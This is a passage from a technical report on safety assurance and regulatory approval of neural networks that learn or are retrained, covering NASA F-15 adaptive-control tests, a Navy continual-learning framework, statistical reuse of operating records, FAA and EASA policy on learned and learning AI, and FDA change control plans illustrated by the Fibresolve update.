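| B | 2° from normal | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Handling improved in three of the four tests, twice by a full level, but got much worse in the fourth. The tendency to oscillate increased in three of the tests. Bomben and colleagues conclude that the networks made the aircraft much more prone to pitch oscillation with this kind of failure. Results for the canard fault were somewhat better, but the fault was less severe than the simulator had predicted, so the networks had less to correct.

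Learning also took time. In one test, Pilot A noticed a significant improvement after the first 30 seconds, and the recorded weights changed at about the same point. The pilots were also getting used to the failures, so small differences are hard to attribute to the networks.

Burken and Larson report that the floating limiter switched the networks off 14 times, but they do not say how many times the pilots had switched them on. The limiter gave little protection against oscillation because it was designed to allow small, rapid corrections. The engineers had prepared for a sudden extreme command, but the main problem in flight was how the networks and the pilot reacted to each other.

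Bomben and colleagues had to tune the system heavily to make it work across its range of speeds and altitudes. They admit that this tuning contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures. NASA continued with an improved controller, which Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

### The Navy's reserve weights

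The F-15's networks learned to correct a control error that sensors could measure directly, but an image classifier has no such signal because nobody labels the images it receives in operation. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues at the US Naval Air Warfare Center address this harder case in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023). They wanted a vision system that could track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships and keep learning as conditions changed.

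In their framework, several networks classify each image. A manager, which is another network, combines the answers using trust scores, such as how closely the image resembles a network's training data. Each classifier has two sets of weights, one that learns and one in reserve. The learned weights replace the reserve only under three conditions:

- A human supervisor approves, unless the operator has turned this requirement off.
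- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The reserve weights fail the standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operator has chosen to maximise performance.

The last condition is sensible because weights that still meet the standards stay in place, along with all the evidence about them, unless the operator chooses otherwise. But Goodman and colleagues do not specify which set of weights classifies images during learning. If it is the learning set, a bad update can affect operation before anyone checks it.

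The checks after an update mainly test for catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose earlier skills when it trains on new data. A network that adapts to fog may get worse in sunshine, because the same weights handle both. A monitor therefore keeps testing the system on a stored set of labelled images. It also tracks the trust scores, which stand in for accuracy on live images. If the test accuracy or the trust scores fall too low, the monitor can alert the users, start retraining or shut the system down.

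A system can forget without its overall accuracy falling. Suppose the stored set has 950 daytime images and 50 night images. The old weights get 905 and 45 right, and the new ones get 925 and 25 right. Both score 95 per cent overall, but accuracy at night has fallen from 90 to 50 per cent. A separate standard for each condition would reveal the drop.

Frequent updates also give unsafe weights more chances to pass the tests. If an unsafe update has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such updates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A system that updates often therefore needs stricter tests than one that updates once a year, and it needs a regular supply of new test images.

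### Tests on rotated digits

The experiments used small images of digits, rotated by different angles and with added noise. One network, trained on 80 images rotated by up to 10 degrees, identified every digit rotated by 10 to 20 degrees but only 22 per cent of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. The perfect score after 80 training images suggests that the first task was very easy.

To detect distribution shift, the researchers trained other networks to reproduce familiar images. These networks made larger errors as the angle moved further from the training range, so the size of the error indicated how unfamiliar an image was.

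The main trials started with classifiers trained on images rotated by 0 to 20 degrees, then rotated the incoming images further at each step. When the angle rose by 10 degrees per step, retraining made no significant difference. In a second set of trials, with steps of 5 to 20 degrees, retraining kept accuracy higher for longer if new data replaced old data quickly. Goodman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets to the speed of change, but their step sizes overlap, and each result averages only three runs.

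The setting that replaces old data quickly is also the most likely to cause forgetting. The researchers report accuracy on the incoming images but not on images from the original angles after retraining, so the trials do not show whether the check for forgetting works. They also designed software to simulate likely future images and predict when the system would fail, but left most of its testing for later. In 2023 the framework was a prototype that had never processed images from a ship.

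### How much the old record should count

Neither project quantified the value of evidence about earlier weights. The F-15 engineers repeated selected tests after changing the configuration, and the Navy framework tests each new set of weights against fixed standards. An aircraft with a long service record needs a more definite rule for how much earlier evidence counts, because gathering evidence from scratch after every retraining could take years.

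Suppose an authority requires 95 per cent confidence that a taxiing network fails in at most one in 10,000 operations. Before engineers retrain it, the network completes 300,000 operations without a failure, which supports 95 per cent confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 100,000.

If they discard the old record, the new version needs ln 20 / 10⁻⁴, or about 30,000, operations without a failure. If they keep it, the new version needs no further operations, but this assumes that retraining did not make failures more likely. If the new version failed once in every 1,000 operations, the combined record would still meet the requirement until about the 23rd failure.

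Salako, Strigini and Zhao have studied a middle course, using the conservative Bayesian method described earlier. Assessors state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. If they are 90 per cent confident of this, and 95 per cent confident that the old version fails at most once in 100,000 operations, the probability that both beliefs are true is at least

0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85.

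The most pessimistic prior that fits this gives an 85 per cent probability to a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000, and 15 per cent to a rate just above one in 10,000. After *n* operations without a failure, confidence that the new version meets the requirement is

0.85(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.85(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.15(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

This reaches 95 per cent after about 13,400 operations, less than half the number needed without the old record.

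| Treatment of the old record | Failure-free operations needed |
|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 0 |
| 99% confident that the new version is no worse | 2,100 |
| 90% confident | 13,400 |
| 80% confident | 20,500 |
| 50% confident | 34,900 |
| Discard it | 30,000 |

At 50 per cent confidence, the old record does not help, and the pessimistic prior requires slightly more failure-free operations than starting again would. An unreliable new version is also more likely to pass the shorter test. A version that fails on average twice in 10,000 operations would have a 7 per cent chance of completing 13,400 without a failure, compared with 0.25 per cent for 30,000.

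Salako, Strigini and Zhao warn that even certainty that the new version is better does not justify starting from the old version's probabilities. Suppose another network has an 85 per cent chance of failing once in 100,000 operations and a 15 per cent chance of a serious flaw that makes it fail once in 100. If retraining changed nothing, 1,000 operations without a failure would practically rule out the flaw. But if retraining partly repaired the flaw, so that a flawed network failed twice in 10,000 operations, the same 1,000 operations would only reduce the probability of a flaw from 15 to about 13 per cent, because the remaining fault would cause fewer failures and be harder to find.

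### Grounds for thinking the new version is no worse

The 90 per cent in the example is a judgment, and retraining makes that judgment difficult. A programmer who fixes an ordinary bug can point to the lines that changed, but retraining may change every weight. Forgetting is also a specific reason to expect some skills to get worse.

The developer's past releases provide some evidence about the next one. But even if 20 releases in a row were no worse than their predecessors, the chance that the next one is worse could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers would also need a long record of each release to know that it was no worse. The same reasoning applies to online learning. Each time the F-15's networks adapted to a failure, that was one trial of the learning method. An hour of steady flight afterwards would add little evidence about how they would adapt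 to the next failure.

Replaying recorded operations is a more direct test. The new version's failure probability cannot be higher than

the old version's failure probability + the probability that the new version fails where the old one succeeded.

If the first term is at most one in 100,000, the second can be as high as nine in 100,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the second term is within this limit takes about 33,000 replayed operations without a new failure. Confidence in both limits together is then at least 90 per cent. The old version's 300,000 operations could supply the recordings if the aircraft stored the images along with its true position. The old record may therefore be more useful as test material than as a count of successes.

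Engineers would have to leave any recordings they used for retraining out of the test, since a network can do well on those without doing well on others. They also could not use recordings to test steering, because the images show the runway from wherever the old network steered the aircraft. A new network would follow a slightly different path and receive different images, so testing the complete taxi run would still require a simulator or a real runway.

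## Aviation and defence authorities on systems that learn

Engineers can propose a rule for how much an old operating record should count, but an authority has to agree before passengers fly with the retrained network. An authority's acceptance can mean four different things, which would look like this for the taxiing aircraft:

- The authority accepts an assurance case if it approves the aircraft on the strength of the argument for G1, instead of requiring a fixed list of development activities.
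- It accepts runtime monitoring if it counts the onboard monitors as part of what keeps the aircraft on the runway.
- It accepts periodic revision if people can retrain the network, revise the argument and submit both for approval.
- It accepts automatic updating if the network or its argument can change in service without anyone approving each change.

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both provide for updates made by people, but neither offers a way to approve automatic updates. The FAA is still investigating assurance cases and runtime monitoring for learned components.

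### Learned AI and learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" models, which developers train offline and then freeze, from "learning" models, which keep adapting in operation.

| | Learned AI | Learning AI |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in service | Fixed | Changes through learning |
| What the developer has to assure | The trained model, before anyone uses it | The learning itself, because nobody can qualify every version |
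| After a change | Each new version goes through safety assurance | No settled method; new rules might require active monitoring or recurrent certification |
| Outlook in 2024 | Harmonised methods for highly critical systems possible in three to five years | At the discovery stage for more than three years |

Whether a system counts as learned or learning AI depends on when changes to it take effect. A network is still learned AI if a developer records images during taxi runs, retrains the network on them and releases a new version. The F-15's networks counted as learning AI. The Navy's system falls between the two, because it learns on board but a supervisor can hold back the new weights.

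For learned AI, the FAA expects the developer to consider, in the initial assurance, the full range of conditions that the product will meet during its life. This is close to the strict view that a sound argument should not need revision. If conditions later move outside that range, the agency would handle the problem through its continued operational safety programme, as it does for conventional equipment. A failure of A1 in the taxiing argument would therefore be an ordinary in-service safety problem and would not require an argument that changes by itself.

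### Assurance cases as grounds for approval

Aviation authorities normally approve software by checking that the developer followed accepted standards, but neural networks cannot meet the standards' tracing requirements. The FAA has therefore worked with NASA and industry on an alternative called the Overarching Properties, which it describes as a way to explore assurance methods based on assurance cases. A developer has to argue that the product has three properties:

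- Intent: the specified behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want.
- Correctness: the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The most developed example for a neural network comes from FAA-sponsored research by engineers at GE. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply the three properties to a hypothetical system that lines up an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. They assign the system to design assurance level A, the strictest, because its failure could be catastrophic. Their earlier example was a function whose failure would have only minor consequences.

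The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own unit, which contains a filter that rejects images unlike the training data and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. A flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. The design is hypothetical, but it uses a real network that other researchers trained on about 179,000 simulator images of one runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The network's mean squared error on test images, combining distance and heading, was 2.7 under cloud, 3.2 in the morning, 3.7 in the afternoon and 15.7 at night.

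Innocuity is the hardest property to argue for, because nobody can identify which parts of a neural network are unneeded. Paul and colleagues instead treat any behaviour that could contribute to a hazard as a failure condition, including a wrong answer to a normal image. Engineers must then mitigate every failure condition they identify by placing a requirement on either the network's unit or the equipment that uses its output. For wrong answers, the requirement is that the flight management system announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

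This requirement shows how an argument can lead engineers to a runtime monitor, but the monitor is weak. The requirement doesn't specify the length of a cycle. If each cycle lasted 0.33 seconds, like the steps in NASA's taxiing model, 10 cycles would take 3.3 seconds, but NASA's group estimated that its aircraft could leave the runway about two seconds after crossing the 2-metre line. The requirement also covers only the case in which all three estimates differ, so two networks that make the same mistake would not trigger an alarm.

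If the three units run the same trained model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, because the model is poor at night whichever camera supplies the image. Suppose each network misleads the aircraft on one landing in 10,000. If the failures are independent, at least two networks fail together on about three landings in 100 million. If 1 per cent of each network's failures affect all three, they fail together on about one landing in a million, more than 30 times as often.

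Paul and colleagues also consider landings with no human supervisor, where an announcement is useless unless another requirement specifies what the aircraft does next. They call the redundancy a simple notional example, and they list how to detect model failures in operation as one of the open questions.

Paul and colleagues describe their approach as "primarily a design time assurance technique". Engineers verify the network after training and optimisation, and again on the hardware that will run it. If they retrained it, they would have to show correctness again, using test data that the developers had kept separate from training. The requirement on the flight management system could stay the same, because it applies to any network that might give a wrong answer. The argument therefore seems suitable for periodic revision, although the study did not try revising it.

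None of this amounts to FAA acceptance. The report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy, and in July 2026 the agency and NASA were still considering the Overarching Properties as the basis for an alternative route to approval. The engineers also presented only an argument pattern whose premises still need evidence, so there is no finished case for an authority to approve or reject.

Pilots may object to the GE argument's basic approach, which is to put safeguards around an opaque network. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's plans, that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for use on board. Better safeguards would not answer this objection, though they might make it less important.

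The British Ministry of Defence already requires safety cases for new systems and, under Defence Standard 00-56, expects contractors to maintain them as the systems change. It therefore accepts assurance cases that people revise, but this does not mean it would accept one that software revises.

### Monitoring in service and monitoring in flight

Authorities use "monitoring" for two activities. In-service monitoring collects data over many flights for people to review, and corresponds to the outer loop described earlier. Runtime monitoring acts within seconds during a flight, and corresponds to the inner loop. The agencies clearly want in-service monitoring, but are less settled on how far runtime monitoring can support an approval.

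EASA's main text on AI is Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025. EASA says the notice is meant to set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. An operator could attach these indicators to claims in a safety case, as UL 4600 does for road vehicles.

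EASA (2026) gave similar advice in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It suggested that the authorities ask applicants how they would detect and manage falling performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and that they ask this before discussing a detailed route to approval.

The FAA also includes in-service monitoring in its plans for learned AI, but it lists runtime assurance, the architecture that Collins Aerospace used for taxiing, as a research topic. It wants to know whether engineers correctly designed the model that judges the main system, why the backup is not the main system if it can guarantee safe performance, and how confident anyone can be in that guarantee.

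The taxiing aircraft needs its network because the backup can only slow or stop the aircraft, and so cannot get it to the runway. The network is harder to justify in Collins's collision avoidance system, where the backup planner proposes a complete alternative manoeuvre. If engineers trust that planner, the network has to offer something better, such as shorter detours, to justify the added complexity. The taxiing demonstration produced no failure rates, so it gives the FAA little basis for judging how much confidence to place in the system.

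The 2024 roadmap calls for safety assurance of each new version, so it does not go as far as the F3269 standard, which aims to avoid recertification. That requirement removes much of the benefit runtime assurance was supposed to bring to systems that learn. An authority could accept the monitors as protection and still insist on examining every network they protect against.

The caution has technical grounds. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a systematic review of certification methods found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Runtime monitoring, formal verification and restrictions on the architecture each met only some of the certification objectives. A runtime monitor can keep an aircraft on the runway without providing evidence that the network does its intended job, and the FAA's rules also require that evidence.

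EASA's latest draft guidance gives runtime monitoring a larger role. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes a proposal for "delegated oversight" of highly automated systems. An independent system would monitor them in place of a human, partly to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. For taxiing, the monitoring system could get much of what it needs from satellite navigation. If it had to recognise people or vehicles from camera images, it would probably need a learned component too, which engineers would also have to assure.

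### Approval after retraining

The FAA sees both an opportunity and a problem in frequent offline updates. Data from service can quickly reveal a weakness and how urgently it needs correcting, but developers can release updates only as fast as they can assure them. The agency therefore wants assurance methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for revisions, though it does not specify how much of the old evidence developers may reuse.

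EASA's position is similar. It told Halldale that learning should happen offline and that updates should go through controlled, documented change processes. In the taxiing argument, this would deal with A2, because a controlled process would prevent an unapproved network from reaching the aircraft.

The amount of evidence required matters because the new version needs a record before it is allowed to operate. In the previous section's example, it needed about 13,400 failure-free operations if assessors gave some credit for the old version, or about 30,000 if they gave none. A fleet making 1,000 taxi runs a day would complete that many in about 13 or 30 days, but the new network could not steer those aircraft without approval.

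EASA's draft guidance offers a partial solution. According to mefby, systems could run in "shadow operations" to gather real-world data. The approved network would steer while the new one processed the same images, and engineers would compare the new network's estimates with the aircraft's true position. As with recorded images, this would test those estimates but not the new network's steering.

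The draft would also allow the required assurance level to be lowered by one for a system that makes flying safer overall, within limits and never for the most catastrophic failures. The developer of a retrained network might want to use the old version's safety record to show this benefit. EASA would then face the same question of whether that record still applies, and wrongly accepting it could reduce the scrutiny of the new version.

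Frequent revision also conflicts with how aviation companies develop equipment. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* contrasts machine learning, in which developers repeatedly collect data and retrain, with aviation standards that divide work into documented phases, each ending with a review. Some researchers propose adapting DevOps, a commercial software method in which development and operation form a continuous cycle. Developers could then prepare revisions faster, but an authority would still have to decide which ones need its approval.

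The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that AI systems should be reassessed periodically, not only when they are updated, to account for changes and keep the systems aligned with technical advances and operational needs. This would help with practical drift, which a process triggered only by the installation of a new version would miss.

The US Defense Department's rules for weapons rely more on repeated testing than on argument. Under the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, changes made after initial operational testing had to go through verification and testing again, including regression tests to check that safety features still worked. This would apply to changes in behaviour caused by machine learning as well as changes written by a programmer. The directive covers weapons, so it would not apply to the Navy's system for tracking activity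 on ships' decks.

Regression testing detects losses of ability, such as the earlier classifier's drop in accuracy at night, only if the tests cover the conditions where they occur. A safety case could help by recording which conditions each claim depends on, so that the test team knows which results to report separately.

### FAA policy and the joint industry standard

The FAA has so far handled AI largely project by project. It agrees on criteria with each applicant in an issue paper and plans to turn these criteria into general policy as it gains experience. It wants to gain that experience first from experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have minor effects.

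The 2024 roadmap set dates for some of the next steps. In a draft policy statement due at the end of that year, the agency would ask applicants to disclose their use of AI early. A draft memo due at the same time would list considerations to discuss with the agency. Papers setting out stable policy for particular uses were to follow in early 2026. The more general advisory circulars had no date, so even under this plan a developer of learned AI would start by negotiating with the agency over its own project.

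Both agencies are also involved with ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard that the industry bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing. It covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee writing it dates from 2019 and includes companies, authorities and universities.

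The FAA's roadmap describes the committee's work as a standard for learned AI, which would exclude online learning. Such a standard could help a developer assure a retrained network as a new version, but it would not provide a way to approve a network that changes in service. A separate document will examine reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. EUROCAE's page on the committee, *WG-114*, describes it as a gap analysis of the standard, with a target date of June 2027.

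The standard, ED-324, has taken longer than planned. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification* reported that the committee had finished its seventh draft and opened it to public comment. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its annual report that June. In August 2026 *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), a study of a model meant to run on board helicopters, cited the 2025 consultation draft.

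### Learning during operation

EASA has the clearest position on online learning of any authority. It told Halldale that, at this stage, "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified ...". It presented the restriction as a way to let companies innovate within manageable safety boundaries.

The 2025 proposal puts this into practice by limiting its scope. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-industry site, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight, and excludes online learning and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. The GE runway-alignment system would therefore be excluded, even though its networks never change in service.

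The target for catastrophic failures helps explain that exclusion. Aviation authorities want them to be "extremely improbable", which 120magl gives as less than once in a billion hours. By the calculation used earlier for runway overruns, showing this through operation alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to reach that total. Evidence for such a system therefore has to come mainly from its design, and there is no agreement yet on what design evidence is enough for a neural network.

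EASA's restriction could also apply to systems whose safety does not depend on the learning. In the Collins architecture, trusted monitors keep the aircraft on the runway whatever the network does, so a developer might argue that the network could safely learn during taxiing. EASA described its proposal as preventing adaptive learning in "safety-related" systems, which leaves some room for that argument, but its statement about certified environments leaves much less. The developer would need EASA to agree that the network was outside the safety function and that the monitors could handle any way it might change.

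In 2026 the agency widened the range of AI it considers, but it has not announced any change to this restriction. In June it released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (software that reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and operations with no human present. A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a controller by trial and error in a simulator, then freeze it before certification, so including the method does not by itself permit learning in flight. Such a controller would be learned AI in the FAA's terms.

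The draft is not binding, and approval of the most automated systems may be many years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals before 2035 for systems that share tasks with people or act under a human override. He gave 2050 as the expected date for systems that nobody can override.

A second regulatory proposal is meant to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviacionaldia, 2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency in September as still moving towards such requirements. EASA's list of recent work for that month's conference included the first proposal and the draft concept paper, but not a second proposal. EASA still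 described the 2025 text as a proposal, so the restriction on online learning indicates what EASA intends to require and is not yet in force.

The FAA leaves more room for online learning but gives it less attention. It writes that a learning system must have safety assurance built into either its operating environment or its learning process. The F-15's floating limiter is an example of the first approach, since it restricted the networks' effect whatever they learned. The Navy's tests of new weights are an example of the second. The FAA warns that a system could learn something inaccurate, or something true only in unusual conditions, and become less safe than it was originally. It considers methods for such systems a lower priority and wants more research before starting focused work on them.

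This is a small advance on 2008, when the FAA had certified no adaptive flight controller for civil airspace. The agency now has a name for the problem and some ideas for new rules, including recurrent certification. Recurrent certification might suit a system that learns slowly, such as maintenance software that adjusts its predictions over several months, but it would not suit the F-15's networks, which changed noticeably within the first 30 seconds of a simulated failure. An authority could approve the networks' limits and learning method before the flight, but it could not certify the new weights before the pilot needed them.

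## Medical devices: approving future changes in advance

An authority that cannot certify every new set of weights can approve changes, and the tests for them, in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes future modifications, how each will be tested, and the likely benefits and risks of making them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those modifications without a new submission.

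The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress put it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C exempts changes that follow an authorised plan, whether or not the device uses AI.

Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. For these, the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* lets the FDA clear a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the changes. A manufacturer therefore can't sell an inadequate device on the promise of improving it later. The section also bars anyone from using a version changed under a plan as a predicate. Otherwise, small performance losses could add up from one device to the next.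 A changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued on 18 August, according to the National Law Review. It keeps the three-part plan from the December 2024 edition. The guidance is not binding, and plans are optional.

### What a plan contains

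The first part, the description of modifications, lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining the model on new data, accepting images from another type of scanner, or improving results for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use.

The second part, the modification protocol, covers data, retraining, testing and release. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If a new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

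The third part, the impact assessment, compares each modified version with the original device and considers the combined effect of all the changes.

The 2024 edition includes hypothetical examples of where the limits lie.

| Software | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Claiming to predict a patient's instability before it begins |
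| Skin-lesion analysis | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Using a thermal camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different standard of correct answers |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Retraining for higher sensitivity | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

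In the ventilator example, the FDA had authorised the change itself, but the manufacturer couldn't follow the agreed method. A significant change outside the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

### Automatic and local updates

EASA excludes online learning, but the FDA is willing to consider it. The FDA's guidance covers software that installs its own modifications, including devices that adapt continuously to new data. The manufacturer must state which updates are automatic and how often it expects them. The FDA suggests limiting the range of automatic updates. In its webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), it urged manufacturers to discuss plans for automatic updates with the agency before applying.

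The guidance does not specify what evidence would be enough. In all its hypothetical examples, the manufacturer tests the new version before releasing it, so the examples are of little help to the developer of a device that learns between one patient and the next.

A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals, if it explains which local conditions justify them. But each version then has fewer patients to test it on. If software detects 9 of 20 patients with a disease at one hospital, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 26 to 66 per cent. A local version could therefore lose a lot of accuracy before local data revealed the loss.

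### Fibresolve's second version

The Californian company IMVARIA makes Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It is meant to be used before invasive tests such as a biopsy. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a plan for future changes. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the plan's requirements and the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Some of them work for IMVARIA.

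| | Second version |
|---|---|
| Modification | Adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity; the original network works alone if these data are missing |
| Training data | The same group of patients as for the first version, more than 2,000 people; 63% had the additional data |
| Test data | The 300 patients from the study that supported the original authorisation, none of them used in training |
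| Minimum performance | Sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80% |
| Comparison with the first version | At most 10 percentage points worse on either measure |

Sensitivity here is the share of IPF patients that the software identifies, and specificity is the share of other patients that it correctly rules out. To pass the comparison, the 95 per cent confidence interval for

new version's result − old version's result

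has to lie entirely above −10 percentage points.

Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent (interval for the difference −1.2 to +9.1 points), and specificity rose from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent (−0.5 to +3.7). The second version therefore passed easily. It did no better on the hardest cases, patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal, for whom both versions had a sensitivity of only 11.8 per cent.

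The evidence that the new version is better is weaker. The published percentages imply that the two versions disagreed on 10 patients and that the new one was right about 8 of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also caution against treating the difference as established.

This test is like replaying recorded taxi runs, but it works better for a diagnostic device because a stored scan is the same whichever version analyzes it.

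Replay becomes less reliable when developers reuse the same patients. Suppose a company tried 10 new models that were no more accurate than the old one, and each disagreed with it on 10 patients. There is a 43 per cent chance that at least one new model would be right about 8 or more of its 10 patients. Nothing suggests that IMVARIA selected its model this way, but every further update tested on these patients would increase the risk that a model looks better by chance. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about test data that they reuse.

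The 300 patients also came from registries and trials that collected data between 2005 and 2018. Their data allow a fair comparison of the two versions but provide little evidence about current scanners and patients.

A margin of 10 points is wide when sensitivity is only 41 per cent. If each release were compared only with the one before it, three releases could each lose 8 points and still pass, which would reduce sensitivity to 17 per cent. To prevent this, the FDA recommends comparing each new release with both the original and the latest version, much as Denney and Pai's risk ratio has to use the original baseline. Fibresolve's 30 per cent minimum would also rule out the second of those releases, because sensitivity would have fallen to 25 per cent.

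Some changes would fall outside any such plan. Researchers have used a related Fibresolve model to predict deaths from several lung diseases. To market that use, IMVARIA would almost certainly need a new submission, because predicting death is a different purpose from diagnosing IPF.

### How many devices have plans

According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had a plan. Fifteen were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. US manufacturers made 17 of the 28. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA had authorised plans through all three of its main approval routes by December 2024.

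These figures cover only one year, whereas more than 1,247 AI devices had been authorised in total by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. No comparable count of plans appears to exist for 2025 or 2026. Manufacturers generally have to make a new submission to add a plan to an older device, which probably slows the spread of plans.

The number of plans also does not show how often manufacturers use them. An update released under a plan needs no new authorisation, so counts of authorisations do not include it. Published accounts such as the one for Fibresolve are useful, although companies may be more willing to publish successful updates than failed ones.

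The FDA wants to extend its detailed guidance on plans for future changes from AI to all medical devices. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on this among the agency's highest priorities.

### How a plan differs from a dynamic assurance case

In the taxiing argument, assumption A2 is that the network on board is the one the engineers tested. A change control plan replaces this assumption with a rule for accepting new networks. When the FDA first authorises a device, it accepts that any version that stays within the plan's limits and passes the agreed tests will be safe and effective. The manufacturer later produces the evidence that a particular version has passed and keeps it in its own records. The FDA doesn't review this evidence before the release, and doesn't intend to reassess the change if the manufacturer makes a new submission.

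ENTRUST, the method for the underwater vehicle, works similarly, except that software fills in the results. With a change control plan, the company fills them in, and it has a commercial interest in a passing result. But the company can also run new clinical tests, which the vehicle's software could not do.

The FDA recommends a table that links each modification to its methods for data, retraining, testing and release. The impact assessment should explain why the tests are sufficient. These contain much of what the argument in an assurance case needs, although the FDA does not require the plan to take that form. But if hospitals later reported poor results for older patients, for example, the table would not show which claims about the device were in doubt.

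A dynamic assurance case and a change control plan differ more when nobody changes the model. In a dynamic assurance case, a shift in the patient population would lower confidence in the claims that depend on the old test data. A change control plan may list such a shift as a reason to retrain, but a manufacturer can choose not to make a planned modification without departing from the plan. The manufacturer still has a general duty to keep the device safe.

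Advance approval also depends on how well its limits are defined. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exemption for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague plan could let through changes that no reviewer had considered.

### Monitoring after release

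Monitoring is the weakest part of the FDA's approach. When the agency consulted on the guidance, some respondents asked how manufacturers should monitor devices that change under a plan. In response, the 2024 edition mainly lists questions for the manufacturer to consider. These include how it will detect falling performance in particular groups, whether it can restore an earlier version, and whether it has a risk-based plan to monitor performance in use and, if not, why it doesn't need one. The guidance sets no minimum amount of data and no level of performance at which the manufacturer must withdraw an update.

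Fibresolve shows why monitoring is difficult. In the test, surgical tissue was available for 94.7 per cent of patients and helped to establish the correct diagnosis. In practice, a doctor might decide after a positive result that a biopsy is unnecessary. If the result was wrong, the patient would miss the test most likely to reveal the mistake. The cone detector would have a similar problem on real roads.

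Even with reliable diagnoses, monitoring would take time. IMVARIA would need about 145 patients with confirmed IPF to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 41 to 31 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If IPF were as common as in the test group, IMVARIA would have to confirm the diagnoses of roughly 520 patients to find that many. Detecting a fall in one age group or at one hospital would take longer.

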